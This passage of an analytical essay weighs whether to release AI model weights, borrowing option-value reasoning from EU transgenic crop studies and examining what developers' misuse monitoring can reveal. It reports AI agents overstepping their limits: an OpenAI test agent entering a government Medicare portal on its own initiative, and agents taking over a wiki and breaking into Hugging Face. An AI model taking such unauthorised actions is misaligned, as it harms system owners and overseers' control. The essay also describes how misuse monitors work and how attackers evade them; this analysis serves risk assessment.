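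They estimated the effect of Bt maize on yields and costs from field trials at Narbonne in 2004, where protesters had destroyed one of the four Bt maize plots. They assumed that the crop would eventually cover 30% of the maize area. They also recalculated the 2004 figures without the EU's price support for maize, which a reform of farm policy was removing.

| | 1995 | 2004 | 2004, without price support |
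|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Reversible benefit per hectare a year | €161 | €145 | €78 |
| Tolerable harm per hectare a year | €139 | €132 | €71 |
| Tolerable harm in total a year | €57 million | €61 million | €34 million |
| Tolerable harm per household a year | €0.39 | €0.39 | €0.22 |

The case for releasing Bt maize had hardly changed, and the small changes came from prices, subsidies and the area of maize grown. Scatasta and her co-authors found little empirical information about the irreversible harm. They took the low figure per household as a strong economic argument against immediate release in both years. They called the hurdles provisional because they had used farmers' revenues rather than the margins they would have preferred.

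Ecologists may well have learned a great deal in those nine years. The study did not review their work, so it cannot show that they learned nothing. But the calculation for 2004 still had no figure for the harm, or even a range, to compare with the threshold.

The EU did use the delay to introduce labelling, tracing and rules for growing modified and ordinary crops side by side, as Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007) point out in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*. They judged that postponing approvals until these were in place was "a wise decision", though an expensive one. By their estimate, Spain gained about €135 million by planting Bt maize early, while France gave up about €310 million over the same five years. Better rules can justify a delay, but their value is separate from QOV because they improve the terms of a release without revealing whether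 the crop is harmful.

Like the beet results, their results for Bt maize supported both immediate release and waiting. The tolerable harm was at least 72 times the irreversible benefits in every country studied, which they considered a good argument for immediate release. But it was below one euro per person a year, which they considered a good reason to wait. Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and the Adoption of Transgenic Crops*, added up the figures for sugar beet and two kinds of modified maize. The EU was giving up about €309 million a year, and the tolerable harm came to €1.83 per household. They read this as a case for prohibiting immediate introduction, but added that its validity would depend largely on consumers' attitudes.

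The estimated benefits were also unstable, although the method treats them as known. In 2005, an earlier paper by Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont estimated that Bt maize would cost French agriculture €18 million a year on maize for animal feed and gain it €1 million on maize for people. *Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, by Scatasta, Wesseler and Nillesen, put the French benefit at €47 million a year, and the 2007 paper put it at €62 million. The tolerable harm changed with these estimates. Two of the papers used the same French hurdle of 1.35 but put the tolerable harm at €59 and €125 per hectare. In the paper with the €125 figure, assuming that farmers respond much less to higher profits cut the tolerable harm by about 80%.

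### The largest harm that would justify releasing weights now

The same reversal works for the running example. Leave the harm from a dangerous release unknown and call it *H*, and let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing now is worth 100 − *pH*. Waiting and learning the truth is worth 90 × (1 − *p*), as long as *H* is above 90, so that a developer that found the model dangerous would keep it hosted. The two are equal when

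H = 90 + 10/p.

If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, it should release now whenever *pH* is below 100, so the largest tolerable harm is 100/*p*.

| Chance that release is dangerous | Largest tolerable harm if waiting reveals the truth | Largest tolerable harm if waiting reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,090 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,090 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 190 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 110 | 200 |

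At a 10% chance of danger, a developer that expects to learn the truth should wait if the harm would exceed 190, which is less than twice the benefits of release. It does not need to know whether the harm would be 600 or 6,000. At a chance of one in a thousand, the harm would have to be about a hundred times the benefits to justify waiting. People who disagree widely about how bad an AI-assisted attack would be may still agree on whether the harm would exceed such a threshold. The gap between the last two columns also shows how much the decision to wait depends on what the developer can learn.

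With a hurdle of 1.86, taken from the crop studies, the tolerable expected harm would be 100/1.86, or about 54. At a 10% chance of danger, that means a harm of about 537, nearly three times the 190 in the table. The figure is higher because the crop hurdle leaves out the value of learning whether the release is dangerous. Open weights also lack a record of benefits, comparable to the two decades of beet margins, that could be used to estimate a trend and volatility.

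*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies real options to AI releases, but its model concerns product updates rather than the publication of weights. In the model, a firm chooses when to issue cheap, reversible patches, when to make costlier changes such as a new base model, and how often to publish performance and safety results.

### Where the comparison with crops fails

The EU could keep modified beet out of European fields whatever American farmers planted, but a developer that withholds its weights cannot stop a rival from publishing a comparable model a few months later. Pindyck notes that the payout rate can stand for the entry of competitors, and a high payout rate nearly removes the hurdle. With a payout rate of 50% a year, 5% interest and 20% volatility, the hurdle would be about 1.04. This calculation counts only the benefits lost by waiting and leaves out the possibility that a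 rival's model causes the harm the developer was trying to prevent.

Geometric Brownian motion rules out sudden jumps. That assumption may be acceptable for farm margins, but it describes misuse poorly. One new method of stripping out safeguards, or one successful attack, could suddenly change the expected harm of an open model, and past volatility would not help predict it. Rare disasters are also harder to learn about than steady damage. Steady damage of €103 million a year has the same average cost as a 1% yearly chance of losing €10.3 billion. The steady damage might show up within a few seasons, but there would be a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in ten years.

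Unlike pollen, people who misuse a model choose their targets and adapt to defences. Researchers could express the harm from modified crops per hectare because they expected it to grow with the area planted. The harm from published weights need not grow with the number of downloads, since a single capable group may be enough to cause it. Monitoring can also change what attackers do. Someone planning an attack may avoid a hosted model because the developer keeps logs, whereas sampling wild beet for modified genes does not change how the genes spread.

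## What can monitoring a hosted model reveal about misuse?

A developer that hosts a model has a better chance of learning about harm while it waits than European governments had with Bt maize, because people who misuse the model usually leave a record on the developer's service. Monitoring does not provide the certainty assumed in the running example, but developers can use it to answer some narrower questions well.

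### From a request to a published finding

Misuse monitoring begins with logging requests, answers and account details. Classifiers, programs that score text for signs of prohibited use, then flag exchanges for closer attention. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it also uses fixed rules, content review and manual analysis. Gizmodo explains that if a ChatGPT user seems to be planning to hurt other people, human reviewers read the conversation and can report an imminent threat to the police.

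Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators work out what a person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and sometimes shares the findings with governments, other firms and the public. Some leads come from intelligence partners or public sources.

| Stage | What the developer can see | What it can miss |
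|---|---|---|
| Logging | Requests, answers and account details on its own service | Work done with other tools, and anything it has agreed not to store |
| Automated classification | Signs of harm, across more traffic than people could read | The purpose of a request that looks ordinary by itself |
| Human investigation | Patterns over weeks, linked accounts, sometimes an employer or a target | Events in a laboratory or on a victim's network, unless the user mentions them or the model takes part |
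| Account ban | Whether the same people try to come back | What they do elsewhere |
| Sharing | What other firms, authorities and victims know, if they reply | Whatever none of them has noticed |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that went through all these stages. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated because the work was planned for a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in regions Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI developers. The platform's operator returned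 within days, and Anthropic inferred from later requests for editing help that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

Classifiers do worse when the harm depends on how a person intends to use an answer. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and that nobody could have seen the deception or the charges from a single conversation.

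Banning users also stops the developer from monitoring them. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude, and Anthropic's logs will not record how the group uses that software. Anthropic might have learned more by leaving the accounts open, but it would have been helping the group build a missile.

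### What the companies have published

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covers a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of bans for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic released the report with the chikungunya case on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

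OpenAI also publishes case studies. The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers social engineering, covert influence and cyber threats. The October edition describes a hacker and a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, who were trying to use AI to make their existing methods faster and less error-prone rather than build new ones around it. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams, the targeting of individuals online and covert influence.

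Google can also see attacks from the victim's side, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a breach. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time, but were also deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour as it ran. The February 2026 edition reported that attackers were getting faster at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. In the May 2026 edition, Google said it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. (A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.) The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it first. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks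 in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Google's September 2026 report of more autonomous uses of AI in live attacks, which leave defenders less time to respond.

| Disclosure | Number of cases | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Several | Recent examples |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One campaign, about 30 targets | The first of its kind that Anthropic knew of |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 | Enough detail to classify the techniques |
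| Anthropic, September 2026 | Seven areas of harm, including six conventional-weapons cases and five biological ones | The "most notable and novel" activity between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | Case studies of abuse it disrupted |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 8 | Case studies |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | A survey of trends, with examples | Mandiant's work on breaches, Gemini (Google's own model) and the group's research |

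Anthropic states outright that its September cases "aren't typical misuse". None of these selections is a random sample, or was meant to be.

### How many people attempt harm, and how skilled are they?

The number of people attempting harm is among the worst documented of the five things a developer deciding on release would like to know. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, so dividing 832 by the number of Claude's users would not give a rate of misuse.

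Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. One account that Anthropic investigated in 2026 belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A small team of Russian freelancers writing software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work.

Anthropic came closer to a usable count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm as well as benefit. Because the search covered a defined period and group, Anthropic could repeat it and compare the results. However, it covers only the institutions that Anthropic identified.

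Developers say more about skill, but they have to infer it from what people type. The August 2025 ransomware case is useful evidence because the seller had a product despite having only basic coding skills. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 actors a risk score from 0 to 100, and found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer considered a cyberattack's sophistication a reliable sign of who was behind it. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

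This makes users' skill harder to judge from logs as models improve. An investigator reading competent malicious code may not be able to tell how much of the skill was the user's. The logs also over-represent clumsy users. Anthropic observes that users who openly state a harmful aim are often unsophisticated, while experts in biology can make the same work look like ordinary science.

### Which tasks do they bring, and does the model help?

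Monitoring best documents the tasks users attempt, because their requests are themselves the evidence. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions and sorted them using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Of the 832 actors, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly all of them malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 actors.

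The proportion of actors with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. A developer that improves its monitoring while it waits will likewise find more misuse, even if misuse has not increased.

It is harder to tell whether the model helped, because a log shows what people did with the model but measuring uplift also requires knowing what they could have done without it. The risk score includes an estimate of the model's contribution, but Guru and colleagues warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Conventional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so someone who writes working malware but has no known victim still gets a score.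 This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but someone can get a high score without causing any harm.

Some of the best evidence on uplift comes from investigators who read a long series of exchanges and judged what the user gained. A researcher working on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. The help was limited partly because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had confined the researcher to two of its weakest models.

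The bird flu finding therefore applies to a weak model with safeguards. A developer considering open release needs to know what the same researcher could do with the strong model and no filters, which logs of the hosted service cannot show. A blocked request is evidence that somebody wanted help, but not of how good the help would have been. Laboratory trials and capability tests are better ways to measure that.

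### Does harm follow?

The clearest evidence of harm comes from cases where the model carried out part of the attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it called GTG-1002 and identified as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which several copies of the model searched for weaknesses, broke into networks and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second.

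Anthropic's investigators spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying organisations that the group had attacked. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was able to confirm that the group had got into a handful of them because the intrusions had passed through its own service. It published its findings on 13 November, according to the announcement of *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

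GTG-1002 is strong evidence about tasks and harm but weaker evidence about uplift. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. The attack tools were mostly open-source programs that anyone could get. A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though perhaps not as many at once. Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how people use other leading models too, but it could see only how Claude was used.

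The case also shows that a developer can miss what makes an attacker dangerous if it only counts techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them because it linked its techniques together with little human involvement. Someone had to read the logs closely in 2025 to notice this and know to look for it later. Ten months after the first report, in 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

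Other cyber cases from 2026 provide equally direct evidence. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to reach data from about 200 of the company's customers.

When the harm happens away from a computer, investigators depend on what the user chooses to mention. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong, so Anthropic believes the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service. If the test had succeeded, the group might not have mentioned it to Claude, and Anthropic might never have learned of it.

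Even so, a model developer can sometimes detect a weapons programme while its engineers are still debugging, which is earlier than anyone used to get warning. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

### Biological misuse

There is very little published evidence on biological misuse. Anthropic believes its five cases from September 2026 are the first evidence any private company has published about possible use of its own platform to develop biological weapons. None of the eight case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report is about biology.

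Two of Anthropic's five cases involve the chikungunya and bird flu research. In the third, a customer of a reseller took about an hour to draft a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involve researchers designing venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifier is designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it mostly let these researchers continue, as Anthropic intended.

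All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It takes the cases as evidence that state-linked institutions are doing potentially dangerous research and want American models for it, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. None of the cases involves an amateur trying to make a weapon, the possibility discussed most in arguments over open weights. Anthropic describes the most substantial research help in the orthopoxvirus application and the toxin designs, and nobody can say whether either case involved misuse.

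Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow good uses and block bad ones when the two look alike, and that advanced biological capabilities should go only to users the company has verified. Anthropic sells hosted access, so this conclusion suits its business, but anyone who hopes to learn from monitoring faces the same difficulty. If an expert reading the full exchange cannot tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, a longer wait will produce more ambiguous cases.

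### How long detection can take

A developer can hold the evidence for weeks before anyone there notices it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test and entered the portal on its own initiative, not because a user was misusing it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents later tabled in Australia's parliament.

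| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, notice the email | 84 |
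| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other national bodies have been told | 92 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government publicly announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

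OpenAI found the incident by searching billions of past test and training runs for unintended behaviour. It could do so only because it had kept the records, and nobody had looked at the relevant ones for up to 54 days. The agent and the test were both OpenAI's own, with no customer's privacy to protect and no hostile user hiding anything.

One incident cannot establish a typical delay, and some detection is faster. The Russian freelancers began their drone project in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned them by the end of August. For GTG-1002, Anthropic says when it detected the campaign but not when the campaign began. Any delay shortens the period that a developer can learn from. If a developer waits six months and needs 54 days to notice an incident, it will base its decision on roughly the first four months of activity. An outside body that relies on the developer to notify it will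 have a shorter period to learn from.

### What monitoring does not cover

Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the service does not keep their requests and answers. A filter can in principle still check each request as it passes, but investigators have no record to review later. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service of this kind, and its customers kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biology safely. Before basing a release decision on its logs, a developer needs to know how much of its traffic is missing from them.

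Intermediaries create a different problem, because the developer sees the reseller's account and not the person behind it. The developer can also end up seeing requests from people who never chose to use its service. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who was analysing camera footage of a single person and believed the model was Moonshot's.

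People also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with default targets in Taiwan, also ran a model on an internal network, where no AI company could monitor the work. Each developer therefore sees only part of the activity, and companies can combine what they have seen only if more than one of them has noticed something.

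Privacy limits how far a developer can fill these gaps. Employees could find more misuse by reading more conversations, but nearly all the people whose conversations they read would have done nothing wrong. The requests the Chinese developers relayed contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, which gives some idea of what ordinary logs contain. Privacy also limits what the public can check. Anthropic did not name the countries and institutions in its biological cases because doing so could endanger the scientists.

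Finally, the companies choose what to publish. In September 2026 outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it promised to publish a framework. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in outside reviewers but set the terms of the review, which covered roughly one week. Like the Medicare portal case, these incidents involved agents acting on their own rather than users misusing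 a model, but the same companies decide what the public hears about both.

A developer deciding whether to publish its own weights can at least consult all of its logs, but a regulator or another developer with a similar model can see only the cases that someone chose to write up.

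## How far should alarms or silence change the decision?

A developer that can read all its own logs still has to decide how much an alarm should worry it and how much a quiet period should reassure it. In the running example, waiting causes a loss of 10 and a dangerous release does harm of 600, and so far the developer has learned for certain whether release is dangerous. Real monitoring can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Its detection rate is the chance that it raises an alarm when release would be dangerous, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when release would be safe.

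### An alarm that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the detection rate is 50%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the chance of danger is still 10%. The developer keeps the model hosted after an alarm and releases it after silence.

| Outcome | Chance | Gain or loss | Chance × gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarm | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, silence | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | −510 | −25.5 |
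| Safe, alarm | 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, silence | 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% | 90 | 76.95 |

The value of waiting is the sum of the last column, 51.45. A developer that waited and learned nothing would get 30, so QOV is 21.45, compared with a QOV of 51 under perfect evidence. That still exceeds the delay cost of 10, so waiting beats releasing now by 11.45.

There is a quicker way to get the same figure. An alarm helps when it stops a dangerous release, which saves 510, and hurts when it stops a safe one, which wastes 90. With detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

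QOV = (0.1 × 510 × d) − (0.9 × 90 × f) = 51d − 81f.

If monitoring detects only 20% of dangerous models, QOV is 10.2 − 4.05 = 6.15. This is below the delay cost, so the developer should release immediately, which yields 40, rather than wait, which yields 36.15. The break-even detection rate solves 51d − 4.05 = 10, which gives about 28%. Waiting can still be justified when monitoring misses seven in ten dangerous models, because each one caught avoids a large loss. At 50% detection, the false-alarm rate could rise to about 19% before waiting was no longer worthwhile.

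The formula applies only if the developer would act on an alarm. When 81f is larger than 51d, the developer does better to ignore the alarms and release, so QOV is zero.

In this example, monitoring has a 90.5% chance of ending in silence, after which the developer releases the model, as it would have done without monitoring. All of the QOV comes from the 9.5% of cases with an alarm, each of which is worth about 226. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, argue that analysts should report the chance of learning nothing useful alongside the average. In one of their cases, conservation managers can move 50 of 100 threatened frogs to a new site that is as likely as not to carry a disease. A test for the disease is worth 10.4 frogs on average, but it has a 39.5% chance of coming back positive, in which case the managers leave the frogs where they are, as they would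 have done without the test. Akinlotan and colleagues suggest that this might put off a cautious manager. A developer's board could easily react the same way to a monitoring programme that usually ends in silence, although the rare alarm may justify it.

### When an alarm should not change the decision

The developer should keep the model hosted only if the chance of danger is above the 15% break-even point. With a 50% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm raises a 10% chance of danger to about 53%. The same alarm raises a 1% chance to only about 9%. The developer should then release the model despite the alarm, because most alarms about such an unlikely danger are false.

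*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) works through an extreme case of this, a blood test for a disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, a baby who tests positive certainly has the disorder. If it gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy babies, a baby who tests positive has a 4.9% chance of having it. If the detection rate also drops from 100% to 90%, that chance falls only to 4.5%. A developer testing for a rare danger therefore needs to know the test's false-alarm rate very precisely before it can interpret an alarm.

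Silence has a similar limit when the developer starts out more worried. At a 20% estimated chance of danger, the developer would refuse to release without further evidence. If monitoring that detects danger 50% of the time raises no alarm, the estimate falls to about 12%, which is low enough to justify release. With a 20% detection rate, it falls only to about 17%, and the developer should still refuse.

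### Why quiet months say little about rare attacks

Suppose a dangerous model would lead to one attack per century and a safe model to none. A dangerous model would then have a 99.5% chance of getting through six months without an attack. If the developer sees no attack in that time, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

(0.1 × 0.995) ÷ (0.1 × 0.995 + 0.9) ≈ 9.96%.

Ten years without an attack would lower the probability to about 9.1%, and halving it would take about 75 years. Watching for an attack for six months has a detection rate of 0.5% and a quasi-option value (QOV) of about 0.25, compared with a delay cost of 10.

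The rule of three, a shortcut from medical statistics, leads to the same conclusion without a starting probability. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate is unlikely to be above about 3/*n*. At that rate, the chance of seeing no events would be only 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero. The rule also works for periods of time. Six months without an attack gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 0.5, or six attacks a year, and it would take 300 years without an attack to lower the bound to one per century.

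*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes this problem for driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more deadly, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars running day and night, that would take about 12.5 years.

Applying the rule to misuse also requires deciding what counts as a trial. A million people asking for recipes provide no evidence about whether the model would help an attacker. If 60 people seriously tried to get help with an attack and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/60, or 5% per attempt, however many other users the service had. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much of the model's use the developer can observe. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report that they have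 not been burgled with one where only 10% report this, and notes that the first is much better evidence that burglary is rare. If a developer's logs leave out resellers' customers or traffic it does not store, its evidence is closer to the second city's.

The trials also have to be independent, but attempts at misuse probably aren't, since one person who finds a way round the safeguards can share it with everyone else. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Software can be very likely to pass extensive testing without a failure even though its failure rate is unacceptably high.

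The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, and using it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a drug given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When they started from a reasonable guess based on the old agent, the same data gave an expected risk of 0.022%. They also return to the blood test, because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound for the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate gave 5.3%. The seemingly cautious bound made the disorder look less likely, and a developer that assumed the worst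 about its false-alarm rate could dismiss a real alarm in the same way.

### Counting warning signs instead of attacks

Frequent events provide evidence faster than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles would be enough to compare the injury and crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

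For a hosted model, the equivalent of minor crashes is serious attempts at misuse. Suppose a dangerous model would attract 20 such attempts a year, because people who find it useful come back and tell others, while a safe one would attract 4. Over six months, the developer should expect 10 attempts if the model is dangerous and 2 if it is not. If it sees exactly 2, the standard formula for counts of independent events (the Poisson distribution) gives that result a probability of 0.23% for a dangerous model and 27.1% for a safe one. The chance of danger falls to

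(0.1 × 0.0023) ÷ (0.1 × 0.0023 + 0.9 × 0.271) ≈ 0.1%.

| Serious attempts seen in six months | Chance that release is dangerous | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | Release |
| 4 | 2.3% | Release |
| 5 | 10.4% | Release |
| 6 | 37% | Keep hosted |
| 7 | 74% | Keep hosted |

If the developer treats six or more attempts as an alarm, its detection rate is 93% and its false-alarm rate is 1.7%. QOV is then about 46, close to the 51 it would be with perfect evidence.

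This is far better than waiting for an attack, but it depends entirely on the two expected rates, which somebody has to estimate. Waymo can compare its cars with police records of human crashes, while no comparable record exists of how many attempts a dangerous model attracts. People planning an attack may also try every well-known model, whether or not it can help them. Both rates would then be the same, and the count couldn't be used to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

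Even moderate doubt about the rates weakens the result considerably. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a dangerous model would show only 4 attempts a year on the hosted service, because most serious attackers avoid it. Seeing 2 attempts in six months then lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.2%, rather than 0.1%. The developer would still release in this example, but the remaining risk is more than twenty times higher. Longer monitoring would help very little, because it can't detect attackers who avoid the service.

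### Why hosted evidence may not apply to open weights

Analysts have objected that Waymo's results may not hold elsewhere, because its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A developer that publishes weights faces a larger version of this problem, since it would be using evidence from a service with safeguards to predict what people will do with a copy that lacks them.

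When a filter blocks a request, the developer never learns whether the answer would have led to harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime on release. Counting only completed harm on a hosted service therefore underestimates the harm from open weights, and the underestimate grows as the filters improve.

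**Monitored users behave differently.** Users who disguise their requests because they are logged make serious attempts look rarer than they would be with a private copy of the model. Close scrutiny can also raise the count of attempts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how doctors find more side effects in patients they examine more often, which can make a drug look more dangerous than it is. A developer that investigates one model much more thoroughly than its comparison models could overestimate that model's danger in the same way. Hobbyists and journalists who test the filters for fun would also inflate the count.

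**Capable attackers go elsewhere.** Hammad and colleagues warn that a trial can mislead if patients drop out for reasons connected with the outcome. Evidence from a monitored service can mislead in the same way if the most skilled attackers leave or never join. If they stay away because of the logs but would use a private copy, the hosted evidence underestimates the number and skill of attackers. If they stay away because they already have an equally good alternative, their absence causes much less bias, since the release would add little to what they can do.

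Fine-tuning or new tools can make an open copy more dangerous than the hosted model, in which case evidence about the hosted model underestimates the risk. That evidence can also overestimate the risk from users with little money or skill, because a hosted service may include search, code execution and powerful hardware that they could not set up themselves.

Together, these problems can reverse the decision. Suppose half the dangers of open release leave no trace in hosted traffic. For those dangers, monitoring raises an alarm only by accident, at the false-alarm rate of 5%. The overall detection rate falls from 50% to 27.5%, and QOV falls from 21.45 to 9.98, just below the delay cost. The developer should then release immediately, even though its monitoring of the hosted service is as good as before.

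That result is uncomfortable because the danger is no smaller, and waiting has only become less useful for finding out about it. At a 20% chance of danger, with the same weakened monitoring, the developer should keep the model hosted even after a silent period.

Use of the open model would provide better evidence than is available before release, but it comes too late to inform the decision. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2025) models a buyer who pays for rough information about a new product, such as reviews, then learns more accurately by using it after purchase. Buyers who can return the product put less effort into research beforehand. A developer cannot take back published weights, so it has more reason to examine the rough evidence carefully before release.

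### What hosted evidence can still contribute

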